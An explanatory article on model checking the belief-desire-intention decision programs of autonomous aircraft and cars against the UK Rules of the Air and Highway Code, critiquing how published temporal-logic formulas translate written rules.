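# Verifying the decision programs of autonomous aircraft and cars against the rules of the air and the road

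## Decision layers, agent programs and model checking

In some autonomous aircraft and cars, a small handwritten program makes the high-level choices, such as whether to taxi, when to give way or where to divert. Since 2011 researchers, many of them at the University of Liverpool, have used model checking, an automatic search through everything such a program can do, to check whether these programs follow the rules that apply to human pilots and drivers. They took the aircraft rules from the United Kingdom's Rules of the Air Regulations 2007 and the road rules from the Highway Code, the official British guide for road users. Model checking is a type of formal verification, which uses logic and mathematics to establish that a system meets a written specification.

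### The missing pilot

Before anyone can operate a new type of aircraft, its manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that the type meets an airworthiness code. This process covers the airframe and its systems but not the pilot, because regulators assume that a suitably qualified crew will fly the aircraft, as Cameron, Webster and colleagues noted in *Certification of a Civil UAS* (2011). (A UAS, or unmanned aircraft system, is the aircraft together with its data links and ground equipment.) When software replaces the crew, that assumption no longer holds, and someone has to show that the software decides as a pilot should. This is necessary even when there is a remote operator, because the data link can drop, and the software then has to make the decisions until the link is restored.

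Cameron and colleagues divided an unmanned aircraft into two parts. The first, the platform, is everything a manned aircraft would also have, and they expected existing regulations to cover it. The second is the hardware and software that reproduce the pilot's functions, for which no regulations yet existed. British guidance at the time asked that an unmanned aircraft be no less safe than a manned one, comply with existing aviation rules, and need no special service from air traffic control. There was no established way to prove any of this. Regulators wanted to see an aircraft before writing the standards that manufacturers wanted before designing one.

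Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), proposed starting with the Rules of the Air. Human behaviour in general is very hard to analyse, but these rules are written down and pilots are supposed to follow them. If every choice the software can make conforms to the rules, a regulator has one piece of evidence that the software decides as a pilot should. They said explicitly that this would not be enough for certification.

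### From sensor readings to decisions

The approach depends on being able to identify where a system makes its decisions. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes a three-layer architecture that many autonomous systems share. The bottom layer is the hardware, such as propulsion, sensors and actuators. The middle layer contains the controllers, such as an autopilot, which handle headings, speeds and other continuous quantities. The top layer is the decision layer, which picks what to do next from a limited set of options. Once the decision layer has chosen a destination, the autopilot can fly there alone, and the decision layer acts again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

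An autonomous system has to turn numbers into statements somewhere between its controllers and its decision layer. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), give the example of a sensor that detects an aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8°, at 161.3 knots. The system can store those figures unchanged, round them to 540, 220 and 160, or reduce them to the single statement that separation from the other aircraft is safe. In the other direction, the decision layer issues a command such as "turn to heading 0", and the heading controller works out how to move the control surfaces until the aircraft points north.

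Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give this translation to a separate component, the abstraction engine. They split the system up partly for practical reasons. The older method describes the whole system as one hybrid automaton, a diagram of states in which each state carries equations for how the continuous quantities evolve. Such a diagram is hard to verify in parts, because the speeds and positions possible in one state depend on the states the system passed through earlier, and the tools scale badly when the decisions become complicated. With a separate decision layer, researchers can check the decisions alone and leave the equations to control engineers. But much then depends on the thresholds the abstraction engine uses. If it labels a separation "safe" at the wrong distance, the decision layer will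 reason correctly from a false statement.

### A program made of beliefs, goals and plans

In most of these studies, the decision layer is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Beliefs are database entries about the program itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the program's long-term aims, which programmers in this field usually call goals. Intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing and the steps it has planned for them. Webster and colleagues stress that these terms are metaphors and do not attribute human mental states to the software.

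The metaphor is useful because each choice then has a recorded reason. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, contrasts such symbolic programs with neural networks and other systems that learn their behaviour from data. People can inspect symbolic programs, but these programs take more effort to write because somebody has to work out the rules, and they are poorly suited to tasks that people cannot put into rules, such as recognising objects in an image.

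Gwendolen is the BDI language in which the Liverpool researchers wrote most of their agents. A Gwendolen program consists of initial beliefs, initial goals and a list of plans, and every plan has the same shape: an event, a guard, and some deeds. Here is a short one from the aircraft agent of Webster and colleagues:

`+!a missionComplete : {B flightPhase(unknown), ¬B connectionOk} <- send(env, connect)`

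The part before the colon is the event. The plus sign means that something has just been added, the exclamation mark means that it is a goal, and the "a" means that the goal is to achieve a state of affairs (a "p" would mark a goal to perform an act). The agent therefore considers the plan when it acquires the goal of completing its mission. The braces contain the guard, a condition on the agent's own beliefs and goals. This guard is true if the agent believes that its flight phase is unknown and does not believe that its connection to the environment is in order. The deeds follow the arrow. This plan has only one, which is to send the environment a message asking to connect.

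In the guard above, ¬ in front of B means that the agent does not believe the connection works, which is different from believing that it does not work. An agent therefore satisfies the guard whether it has received bad news about the connection or no news at all.

A running Gwendolen program repeats a cycle in which it turns new perceptions into beliefs, processes messages, selects an intention and a plan whose event and guard fit, and carries out deeds. Those deeds may add or remove beliefs, set further goals, or send a command to the controllers, and so may trigger other plans. Individual plans are easy to read, but the combined effect of dozens of them is much less obvious and needs checking.

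### Searching every run

*Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) compares three broad ways to establish what a program does. Testing is fast, but it covers only the cases that somebody tried. Theorem proving covers all cases, but experts have to guide most of the proof. Model checking also covers all cases and is automatic, but it needs computer time and memory. The user supplies a property, which is a formula that every run of the program should satisfy, and the model checker searches for a run that violates it. If it finds one, it prints the run step by step as a counterexample, which makes it a good debugging tool. If it exhausts the possibilities without finding one, the property holds.

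Model checkers traditionally check a model, a simplified description of the system in a language made for the purpose. SPIN, a widely used model checker, takes models written in PROMELA. A proof about a model applies to the real program only if the two match. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2006), in *Verifying multi-agent programs by model checking*, addressed this problem by automatically translating agent programs into PROMELA or Java. This worked for one agent language, AgentSpeak, but someone would have had to encode every other language by hand.

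Program model checking examines the program directly instead of a separate model of it. Java PathFinder, which NASA's Ames Research Center developed, is a modified version of the virtual machine that executes Java programs. It can save a point in the execution, follow one branch to its end, then return to the saved point and follow the next. Gwendolen's interpreter is written in Java, so Java PathFinder can run it. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) adds the ability to check the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions against the property during execution. AJPF works for any BDI language whose interpreter uses the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a shared Java toolkit.

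Checking the agent program directly is slow. When Webster and colleagues checked the same three Rules of the Air by both methods in 2011, SPIN needed milliseconds for each rule on their PROMELA model, while AJPF needed minutes or hours on their Gwendolen agent. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, later made AJPF export a model of the agent program that SPIN or the probabilistic model checker PRISM could then examine. Checking the program itself is an advantage only if that program is the one on board. If the aircraft runs compiled code in another language, as Webster and colleagues acknowledged, then the Gwendolen version is also a model, and someone has to show that it is accurate.

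While AJPF runs an agent, an environment model stands in for the outside world and supplies the agent's perceptions. The usual model is deliberately crude. Researchers read the agent's plans to see which perceptions could affect it, then write an environment that supplies or withholds each one at random. Fisher and colleagues explain that AJPF explores both outcomes of each random choice, so it checks the agent against every combination of inputs. Some of those combinations could never occur in reality. A property that passes therefore holds for any sequence of these inputs, but a failure may come from an impossible sequence, which the researchers then have to rule out with an explicit assumption.

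### Always, eventually, until

The properties use linear temporal logic, or LTL, in which a run is a sequence of states and each basic statement is true or false in each state. For statements p and q:

- □p, read "always p", is true if p holds now and in every later state.
- ◇p, read "eventually p", is true if p holds now or in some later state.
- p U q, read "p until q", is true if q holds now or in some later state and p holds in every state before that one.

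A program satisfies a formula if all of its runs do. "Always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) can each be defined using the other, since □p is equivalent to ¬◇¬p, which means that p never fails.

These operators are stricter than the English words in some ways and looser in others. "The aircraft waits until it has clearance" sounds true of an aircraft that waits all day for a clearance that never comes, but the LTL "until" formula is false of that run because it requires the clearance to come. AJPF also has a "release" operator, which allows for the clearance never coming. "Eventually" has no deadline, so an event a million steps away satisfies it as well as one a single step away. The position of □ also affects the meaning. □(blocked ⇒ wait) requires the vehicle to wait whenever the way is blocked, whereas blocked ⇒ □wait requires it to wait for ever if the way is blocked at the outset.

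To these AJPF adds operators that refer to the contents of the agent. Dennis and colleagues define them in their 2013 paper as follows.

| Operator | True in a given state if |
| --- | --- |
| B f (belief) | f follows from the agent's stored beliefs |
| G f (goal) | f is among the agent's goals |
| I f (intention) | f is among its goals and it has selected a plan for achieving f |
| A f (action) | f was the last action to change the environment, and this agent took it |

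A fifth operator, P, refers to what is perceptible in the environment, whether or not the agent has registered it. One of their examples concerns a robot that searches rubble for survivors:

B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them (∨ means "or"). Checking a formula like this tests the robot's reasons for acting as well as its actions.

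The belief operator in this language applies only to simple statements. Fisher and colleagues propose the general principle that an agent should never intend a course of action it believes will eventually lead to something bad. The grammar in the 2013 paper can't express this principle because it doesn't allow "eventually" inside a belief. Researchers can instead use it to check particular formulas about particular beliefs.

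### Four cases, and then too many

A toy agent shows what the search involves. It controls an aircraft at the airport ramp. In each round it discards its old beliefs, receives two yes/no inputs (whether the controller has given clearance and whether the way ahead is blocked), and then either taxis or waits. It should taxi only if it has clearance and the way is not blocked. Suppose there is also a faulty version, whose programmer left the blockage check out of the guard.

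| Clearance? | Blocked? | Correct program | Faulty program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | taxi | taxi |
| yes | yes | wait | taxi |
| no | no | wait | wait |
| no | yes | wait | wait |

The two programs differ in one of the four rows, so a tester who tried only the other three would pass both. A model checker tries all four rows and can check the property □(B blocked ⇒ ◇A wait), which means that whenever the agent believes the way is blocked, it eventually waits. If there is only one round, the correct program passes and the faulty one fails in the second row.

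The formula is harder to get right when the agent decides repeatedly. Suppose the faulty agent taxis towards an obstruction in round one, then loses its clearance in round two and waits. The formula is true of that run, though the aircraft may already have hit something. The checker still finds the fault, because in another run both answers stay "yes" for ever and the agent never waits. The blunter property □(B blocked ⇒ ¬A taxi) can fail even when the program is correct. Suppose the correct program properly taxis in round one and a blockage appears in round two. Just after the belief arrives and before the agent responds, its last action is still "taxi". Whether the checker examines that instant depends on the interpreter, since Dennis and colleagues, in their 2011 article, let the interpreter's designer decide which points in the cycle count as states.

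Two yes/no inputs give four cases in one round, 16 sequences over two rounds and 64 over three. With k inputs over n rounds there are 2^(kn) sequences, so ten inputs give 1,024 combinations in the first round and more than a million sequences by the end of the second. Model checkers reduce the work by not exploring the same state twice. The toy agent stores nothing between rounds, so it has only a handful of distinct states however long it runs. A useful agent has to store information, and each yes/no belief it keeps can double the number of distinct states. Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion, and it is the main limit on model checking.

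It also explains why the decision layer has to be small and its beliefs coarse. An altitude in whole feet from 0 to 10,000 has 10,001 possible values, while an alert that the aircraft is too low has two. Webster and colleagues designed their aircraft agent to query its subsystems one at a time, partly to reduce the number of possible combinations.

### What a successful check establishes

When AJPF finds no violation, the program satisfies the formula, given the environment model. That result doesn't prove that the vehicle obeys the rule or that it is safe, which are separate claims. The toy agent illustrates the difference. Its correct version never chooses to taxi unless it believes it has clearance. If the radio system picks up a clearance meant for another aircraft and passes it on, the program still satisfies the formula, but the aircraft breaks the rule against taxiing without permission.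 If the clearance is genuine but a fuel truck is standing where neither the controller nor the sensors can detect it, the aircraft obeys the clearance rule but drives into the truck.

To show that the system obeys the rule, and not just the formula, one must establish that the formula means what the rule means, that the agent's beliefs are true when it matters, and that the controllers carry out its commands. Model checking the agent establishes none of this. Luckcuck uses an old software engineering distinction between verification, which checks whether engineers are building the product right, and validation, which checks whether they are building the right product. AJPF verifies a program against a formula, but people who know the rule have to judge whether the formula is the right one. Even obeying the rule does not guarantee safety, because written rules do not cover every situation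 and a competent pilot sometimes has to break one to avoid an accident.

The usual aim of verification is to prove □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues at Liverpool deliberately chose a narrower claim, □B¬bad, because no model of the real world is good enough to support the original. This formula requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, which is stronger than their reading of it, that the agent never believes something bad is happening. An agent with no information about a nearby aircraft would satisfy their reading but not the formula, because it believes neither that the aircraft is too close nor that it is far enough away.

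On either reading, the guarantee covers decisions but not their effects. Fisher and colleagues defend it by arguing that people judge one another in the same way, and consider someone to have behaved safely if they took all the available information into account and competently made the safest choice they could, even if that information was wrong. They add that safety analysts rarely examine a human pilot's choices and instead assume that a pilot with the right information will try to preserve the aircraft. Analysts can check that assumption for a BDI agent.

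## Turning a written rule into a logical formula

A model checker needs a formula, but the rules of the air and the road are in English. The translator must decide which facts the formula will mention, when each must be true, and how to handle words such as "safe" that the rule does not define. A simple way to test the formula is to imagine a few short runs, judge whether the vehicle obeyed the rule in each, and compare those judgments with whether the formula is true. Several published formulas fail this test, some on very ordinary runs.

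Nobody has to settle these questions in advance for human drivers. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) points out that a driving examiner interprets the Highway Code and watches for breaches of that interpretation. Replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout the Code would leave it just as imprecise, and a model checker cannot interpret it.

### Choosing the rules

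The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007 contain about 15,000 words plus images. In 2011 Webster and colleagues formalised three of the rules: aircraft approaching each other head-on must turn right, aircraft near an aerodrome must make any turns to the left unless told otherwise, and aircraft must not taxi without permission. They wanted rules that were clear, applied to a simple flight, and might conflict. The first two conflict when an aircraft near an aerodrome meets another head-on. They left out rules with specific heights and distances because their model contained no such values. They also postponed rules that depend on likelihood, expectation or another pilot's intentions.

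Even these three needed simplifying. A pilot near an aerodrome may learn from the traffic pattern, ground signals or a controller that turns should be to the right. The formula uses one statement, toldOtherwise, for all of these sources.

By 2014 Webster and colleagues had formulas for seven rules. They also mention a 2012 master's thesis at Liverpool in which Liu translated sixty Rules of the Air into LTL, concentrating on the translation rather than on checking an aircraft. They take this as further evidence that LTL suits the job. Liu's thesis does suggest that the three rules from 2011 were not unusually easy to translate. But a valid LTL formula can still differ in meaning from its rule, so the number of rules translated is weak evidence until somebody has compared each formula with its rule.

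Some requirements cannot currently be translated into logical formulas. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of regulations that refer to what a pilot with a certain level of skill could do.

### The head-on rule

The rule applies when two aircraft in the air are approaching head-on, "or approximately so", and there is a danger of collision. Each must then alter its course to the right. Webster and colleagues gave their 2011 agent this formula:

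□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

In words, whenever the agent believes an object is approaching, it believes its direction is to the right. A single belief now covers the geometry, the fact of being airborne and the danger. This simplification is reasonable if engineers check separately that the sensor raises its alert in the correct circumstances.

The formula has no "eventually" in it, so both beliefs must be present in the same state, with no time for the agent to react. The agent manages this because its plan for handling an approaching object sets the direction to "right" before adding the belief objectIsApproaching. The sensor's alert arrives earlier and under a different name, which the formula doesn't mention. The formula therefore catches an agent that begins the manoeuvre and turns back too soon. Judging by the few of the agent's 44 plans that Webster and colleagues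 printed, it would not catch an agent that ignored the alert altogether, because that agent would never acquire the belief objectIsApproaching.

The 2014 formula from Webster and colleagues is different:

□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

If the agent believes there is an intruder aircraft, it eventually believes that it is in the emergency-avoid phase of flight. Sogokon and colleagues call this shape, □(P ⇒ ◇Q), the response pattern and say it is very common. It suits an agent that needs several steps to react. But an agent that enters the emergency-avoid phase an hour after noticing an intruder also satisfies the formula.

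The formula also does not mention turning right. In the 2014 design, the agent chooses only the phase, and a separate component, the Planner, works out the route. Webster and colleagues consider the formula adequate because the Planner's emergency route will steer the aircraft to the right. They therefore assume that the Planner, which is outside the agent they were checking, fulfils the rule's central duty.

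They use the same formula for two further rules. One makes the commander responsible for taking "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, even with clearance from air traffic control. They argue that changing phase is the only thing this agent can do about an intruder, so an agent that always changes phase has taken all possible measures. On that reading, an agent designed with fewer options has less to do to comply. One that could also climb, slow down or radio the other aircraft would have to do more. A regulator would surely want to know whether one option is enough, which the formula doesn't address.

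The other rule forbids flying so close to another aircraft as to create a danger of collision. The formula, however, describes how the agent reacts after it acquires the belief, when the aircraft may already be too close. Webster and colleagues therefore also assume that the sensor detects every intruder and that the Planner always chooses routes that avoid other aircraft.

A formula closer to the head-on rule might look like this:

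□(B headOnDanger ⇒ (¬B tooClose U (A turnRight ∨ ¬B headOnDanger)))

Once the agent believes there is a head-on danger, it must either command a right turn or see the danger pass, and it must not believe the aircraft are too close before one of those happens. This version restores the right turn and replaces "eventually" with a limit that matters to a pilot. However, the agent itself has to command the turn, somebody has to choose a distance for "too close", and an intruder that first appears inside that distance makes the formula false even if the agent acts correctly. The researchers would have to exclude that case with an assumption about the sensor's range.

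### Prohibitions, and a flight that never leaves

The taxiing rule translates much better. The 2011 formula is □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven), and in 2014 Webster and colleagues added matching formulas for lining up and taking off. A ban on doing one thing without another becomes a requirement that whenever the first is true, the second is too. Timing is not a problem because the permission has to come before the act. The formula does not specify where the aircraft may taxi, and Webster and colleagues assume that the Planner only produces routes that the controller has cleared.

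They formalised another prohibition in two ways. The rule, which forbids flying closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, comes from the part of the Rules on low flying, but they adopt it as a general minimum separation. The first version is again a response, in which an alert from the sensor eventually leads to the emergency-avoid phase. The second is □¬B separationUnsafe, for a model that contains distances and adds the belief exactly when the separation falls below 500 feet. This second version preserves the prohibition, because it is false if the aircraft reacts too late to stay 500 feet away.

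Their formula for bad weather is too strict instead of too loose. Under the rule, an aircraft that cannot contact its destination by radio must not begin the flight if the destination is in a control zone and the forecast there is poor. With "poor" standing for that whole combination of beliefs, and "ramp" for the belief that the aircraft is waiting at the ramp, the formula amounts to:

□((ramp ∧ poor) ⇒ □ramp)

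The inner □ keeps the aircraft at the ramp for ever, although the rule allows it to leave once somebody repairs the radio or the cloud lifts. Webster and colleagues explain that the aircraft "will never taxi, take-off, fly, etc.", so they apparently intended this. The "release" operator, R, would fix the mismatch. In p R q, q has to hold up to and including the moment when p becomes true, or for ever if p never does. So □((ramp ∧ poor) ⇒ (¬poor R ramp)) keeps the aircraft at the ramp only until conditions improve.

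### Three rules for road junctions

In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) translated the first three of the Highway Code's fourteen rules on road junctions into LTL. Their statements name the participants, as in enter(AV, JC) for the autonomous vehicle entering the junction. The versions below omit the participants but keep the structure.

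Rule 170 advises drivers to watch out for other road users, to give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and not to cross or join a road until there is a safe gap. For when the car may enter, the formula is:

□((watch ∧ ¬cross ∧ gap) ⇒ ((gap ∧ ¬cross) U enter))

Suppose the car is watching, nobody is crossing and there is a gap. Before the car moves off, a cyclist rides across, and the car stays where it is. A human driver would have done the same, but the formula is false for this run because its "until" requires the gap to stay open, and everyone else to stay out of the junction, until the car enters. The formula therefore constrains the cyclist, whom the car's program cannot control.

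If there is never a gap and the car drives in anyway, the condition before the arrow is always false, so the formula is true. A second formula, □((watch ∧ cross) ⇒ giveWay), applies when somebody is crossing, but only if the car is watching. Watching is the first thing the rule requires of the driver, but both formulas make it part of the condition, so a car that never watches satisfies both.

Two short formulas come nearer to the rule:

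□(enter ⇒ (gap ∧ ¬cross))

□(arrive ⇒ (watch R ¬enter))

After arriving at a junction, the car must watch before it enters, and it may enter only when there is a gap and nobody is crossing. A car that waits forever satisfies both requirements. Requiring the car to eventually cross takes another formula, with an explicit assumption that other road users keep leaving usable gaps.

Rule 171 is about stop signs. The driver must stop behind the line and then wait for a safe gap before moving off. The formula is:

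stopSign ⇒ □(stop U (gap ∧ (gap U enter)))

The □ sits inside, so everything after it has to hold in every state from the start. In each state, including those after the car has crossed, there must be another entry still to come, so the car has to keep entering junctions for ever. The first "until" causes a worse problem, because a gap that lasts until the car enters satisfies it at once and the car doesn't have to stop at all. A stop sign requires drivers to stop even when the road is empty.

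The repair again requires two formulas, □((arrive ∧ stopSign) ⇒ (stop R ¬enter)) and □(enter ⇒ gap). The table compares them with the original formula on four runs, all with a stop sign present from the start.

| Run | Obeys rule 171? | Original formula | Repaired formulas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car stops, waits for a gap, enters and drives home for good | yes | false | true |
| The car stops and waits for ever because no gap appears | yes | false | true |
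| The car stops, then enters without a gap | no | false | false |
| The road is always clear, and the car keeps coming back and driving through without stopping | no | true | false |

Rule 172 requires drivers to give way to traffic on the main road when they emerge from a junction with broken white lines across the road. The formula is:

□((onRoad ∧ enter) ∧ ((brokenLine ∨ giveWaySign) ⇒ giveWay))

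The "and" in the middle requires the car to be on the road and entering the junction in every state, so the formula is false if the car is still approaching at any moment. This looks like a slip, since the English description beside the formula is about what the car should do when it enters. Moving the first part into the condition gives □((onRoad ∧ enter ∧ (brokenLine ∨ giveWaySign)) ⇒ giveWay), which fits the description. But it still requires the car to give way at the moment it enters, and giving way normally means not entering yet. It would be clearer to write □((enter ∧ (brokenLine ∨ giveWaySign)) ⇒ ¬mainRoadTraffic), where mainRoadTraffic means that traffic on the main road is close enough for the car to get in its way.

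Alves and colleagues used the LTL formulas as a first step towards a design and then checked 30 separate properties, so the faults in the LTL are not faults in the verification. Of these properties, 18 are for UPPAAL, a model checker for models with clocks, and 12 are for AJPF. Several have the same form as the repairs above. One AJPF property, for example, requires that whenever the car enters, it does not believe there is a road user in the way. However, none of the 30 requires the car to stop at a stop sign. The LTL faults matter most to anyone who wants to reuse the LTL formulas in a "digital highway code", a version of the rules for machines, which is one use Alves and colleagues have in mind.

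The formulas also depend heavily on the words "safe gap". In an earlier paper, *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher use this one term for any situation in which the car has to take extra care, including crossing a box junction or waiting in a lane to turn. This keeps the language small, but it leaves the hard judgement of what is safe to whoever programs the car's perception. Other researchers have tried to define such words. According to Sogokon and colleagues, Rizaldi and colleagues, working on German overtaking rules, had to give "endangered" a precise meaning before they could formalise the ban on endangering a vehicle behind, a step they called "concretisation". The formula then has an exact meaning, but the researchers chose it, and a court might prefer another.

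### Conditions that never arise

An implication p ⇒ q is true whenever p is false, so if p is false in every state of every run, □(p ⇒ q) is true whatever q is. Logicians call such a formula vacuously true. A model checker reports it as an ordinary pass, which the user can easily mistake for evidence of good behaviour, as in the example of the car that never looks.

Another seems to have got into the AJPF properties for the road agent. Two of the twelve have no □ at the front. One of them is:

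(B sign ∧ B stopped) ⇒ □G enterUsingRules170and171

Without an outer □, the condition matters only in the first state of the run. In the program that Alves and colleagues printed, the agent acquires the belief "stopped" only after it reaches the junction and checks the sign. If it starts without that belief, as it appears to, the property is true before the agent has done anything. Simply adding □ at the front would make the property too strong, because the agent would have to keep the goal for ever. Alves and colleagues probably wanted something like □((B sign ∧ B stopped) ⇒ ◇G enterUsingRules170and171).

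The aircraft formulas can be vacuously true for part of a flight. The 2014 agent of Webster and colleagues polls its detect-and-avoid sensor only in the cruise and emergency-avoid phases, so it receives no new alerts during the approach to an aerodrome. If another aircraft comes towards it during the approach, the agent doesn't form the belief intruderAircraft, and the head-on formula remains true however close the two aircraft get.

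The 2011 formulas contain a subtler case. In their SPIN version, the formula for turning left near an aerodrome had an exception for an approaching object. Webster and colleagues left this exception out of the AJPF version:

□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right))

Suppose an object approaches while the agent believes it should change heading near an aerodrome, and nobody has told it otherwise. The head-on formula requires the agent to believe that its direction is right, but the aerodrome formula forbids that belief. No such state could satisfy both formulas. The agent passed both checks, so this combination of beliefs can't have occurred in any state that AJPF examined. Webster and colleagues picked these two rules partly because they might conflict, but the conflict never appeared in the beliefs that the two formulas mention.

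The environment model can cause vacuity too. Webster and colleagues warn that the checker may examine less of the program with a more realistic model than with a crude one. If the model gives every aircraft a position and a speed, the intruder may never approach head-on. The sensor then never raises its alert, and the checker never reaches the plans that respond to the alert. A model that switches the alert on and off at random doesn't have this problem.

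Before relying on □(p ⇒ q), the user can, with little extra work, check □¬p, which states that the condition p never arises. This check should fail, and the counterexample will be a run in which p does arise. If it passes, □(p ⇒ q) is true regardless of q.

### "As soon as it is possible"

Webster and colleagues single out one Rule of the Air as hard to express with LTL's usual operators. Under this rule, an aircraft that has landed must move clear of the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so". The formula "eventually clear" is too weak because it sets no time limit.

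They suggest two ways round this. The first is to use LTL's "next" operator, which refers to the following state, to require the agent to direct the aircraft off the landing area without delay. But a state is a step in the program's execution, and LTL doesn't fix how long a step lasts. The second is to use a model checker that handles real time and can express a limit such as "within 5 seconds". Sogokon and colleagues describe logics built for this purpose, metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic, in which ◇[0,T] means "at some point within the next T units of time". Such a limit can be tested, but the engineer has to choose the number because the rule doesn't give one. The formula also has to account for the word "possible", presumably by starting the time limit when there is a free exit from the runway.

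Alves and colleagues met the same difficulty on the road, because the Highway Code doesn't specify how long a driver should look or wait. They chose limits for their UPPAAL model by counting the directions a driver has to check, two at a T-junction and three at a crossroads, and adding one or two time units for the car to act. In the model, the car watches while its clock reads between 0 and 3, waits while it reads between 1 and 5, and enters no earlier than 2. They acknowledge that these limits don't come from any Highway Code, but argue that verification showed them to be reasonable and that a digital highway code could include them as recommendations. That conclusion goes too far, because verification shows only that the model keeps to the limits they built into it. Deciding whether the limits suit real junctions would require evidence about traffic, and the model's time units don't represent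 seconds.

### MUST, should and may

In the Highway Code, "MUST" marks a legal duty and "should" marks advice. Rule 170 opens with "should", while rules 171 and 172 contain "MUST". LTL doesn't distinguish between them, because a run either satisfies a formula or violates it. Alves and colleagues had already dropped the distinction in the English descriptions beside their formulas, where they wrote that the car "should stop" at a stop sign. Someone who receives a counterexample therefore can't tell from the formula whether the car has committed an offence or ignored advice.

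The formula for Rule 172 also loses some detail. In the rule, drivers MUST give way when emerging across broken white lines, while a "Give Way" sign or a painted triangle is only described as something they may find on the approach. The formula attaches the same duty to the lines and to the sign.

Permissions are harder still. The earlier paper by Alves and colleagues has this version of rule 170:

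□(watch U (¬cross ∧ gap)) ⇒ ◇enter

They read the last part as "at some time the AV may enter", but ◇enter means that the car does enter at some time. LTL describes what happens in a run and has no operator for what is allowed. Some other logics can express possibility. Sogokon and colleagues give the example that it is always possible for a robot to reach a certain place, which computation tree logic can express and LTL cannot. Possibility is still different from permission, since a faulty program may be able to do what the law forbids. Deontic logics have operators for obligation and permission, but AJPF's property language does not.

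It is usually enough to formalise the limits on a permission, such as "the car enters only if there is a gap", and leave out the permission itself. The difference between MUST and "should" can be recorded outside the logic by labelling each formula with the legal status of its source sentence. A rule that contains both kinds of sentence then needs at least two formulas.

### Making the translation more mechanical

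Alves and colleagues tried to make the translation more systematic by defining a small language for junction rules. The language has terms for objects, such as junctions, stop signs and road users, and fourteen names for actions, including "stop", "watch" and "enter". Its grammar fixes how a rule may combine these terms, and each rule consists of a context, an arrow and a result. They also describe how to turn the rules into plans for a BDI agent. The rule supplies the goal, facts about the junction become beliefs, and the actions go into the bodies of the plans.

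A scheme like this forces the translator to list everything a rule mentions, and it makes the step from formula to program easier to follow. But a mistake in the scheme can recur in every rule. The grammar puts □ at the start of the context, and in the version of rule 170 above, □ covers only the condition. The duty then arises only if the condition holds in every state of the run, and a single state in which it fails makes the whole formula true. By 2021 Alves and colleagues had moved the brackets for rule 170 so that □ covered the whole implication.

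A grammar check can't detect this kind of error, because the formula is well formed either way. The same problem arises when judging formulas drafted by a language model. Checking that they are legal LTL is not enough, as all the junction formulas above would pass. Comparing them symbol by symbol with an expert's version is not much better, since two formulas that look quite different can be equivalent, while moving one bracket can reverse the verdict on an ordinary drive. A useful accuracy score would count how often the drafted formula gives the same verdict on a particular run as a person who knows the rule, including on runs in which the vehicle breaks the rule.

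## The unmanned aircraft studies and what they proved

### Three rules and a planted mistake

In 2011 Webster and colleagues first built a decision layer from simple if-then reactions, such as turning right when an aircraft approaches head-on. They consulted researchers at BAE Systems, a British aerospace company, before writing it. The model has four processes that exchange messages. A sensor unit reports approaching objects, a navigation manager reports when the aircraft is off course, an air traffic controller grants or refuses permission to taxi, and the Executive makes the decisions.

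The Executive records the stage of the flight in a single variable, with values such as waiting at the ramp, taking off and avoiding a collision. When the sensor unit reports an object ahead, the Executive switches to collision avoidance and sets its direction to the right. Once the object has passed, the Executive returns to what it was doing. The sensor unit and navigation manager can send alerts at any time, and SPIN explores every order in which the alerts can arrive. The Executive satisfied all three chosen rules (turn right when head-on, turn left near an aerodrome, don't taxi without clearance), and each check took milliseconds.

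Webster and colleagues then rewrote the Executive as a BDI agent with 44 plans. They moved the other three components into the Java environment model, partly so that they could later replace them with a flight simulator. The new agent passed the same three checks, but each took minutes or hours. They accepted these times because a BDI language makes complicated behaviour easier to write, such as the plans they later added to let the aircraft turn left in certain encounters. A counterexample from AJPF also includes the agent's beliefs and goals at the moment of failure, which helps a programmer find the cause.

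The researchers planted a mistake to see whether the checks could catch it. When the agent learns at the same time that an object is approaching and that it needs to change heading, the correct plan deals only with the object. The faulty plan set goals to do both. Near an aerodrome, the aircraft would start turning right to avoid the object and then turn left to get back on course. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on rule, because the agent still believed that an object was approaching after its direction had stopped being "right".

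This is a realistic mistake, and testers could easily miss it because it appears only when two alerts coincide. But it is a single mistake, and the researchers already knew their formulas when they chose it. Planting dozens of different faults and counting how many the three properties caught would have given a better idea of how much assurance a pass gives.

### A sensor that misses one object in twenty

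These checks assumed that the sensor unit never misses anything. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a longer technical report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues on the same work, dropped that assumption. The researchers rebuilt the reactive Executive in PRISM, which calculates probabilities, and confirmed that it obeyed the three rules in every run with a perfect sensor. When they reduced the sensor's accuracy to 95%, the Executive began to avoid the object with probability 0.95 on each alert and otherwise carried on flying normally. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.867 that the Executive would respond correctly throughout a run.

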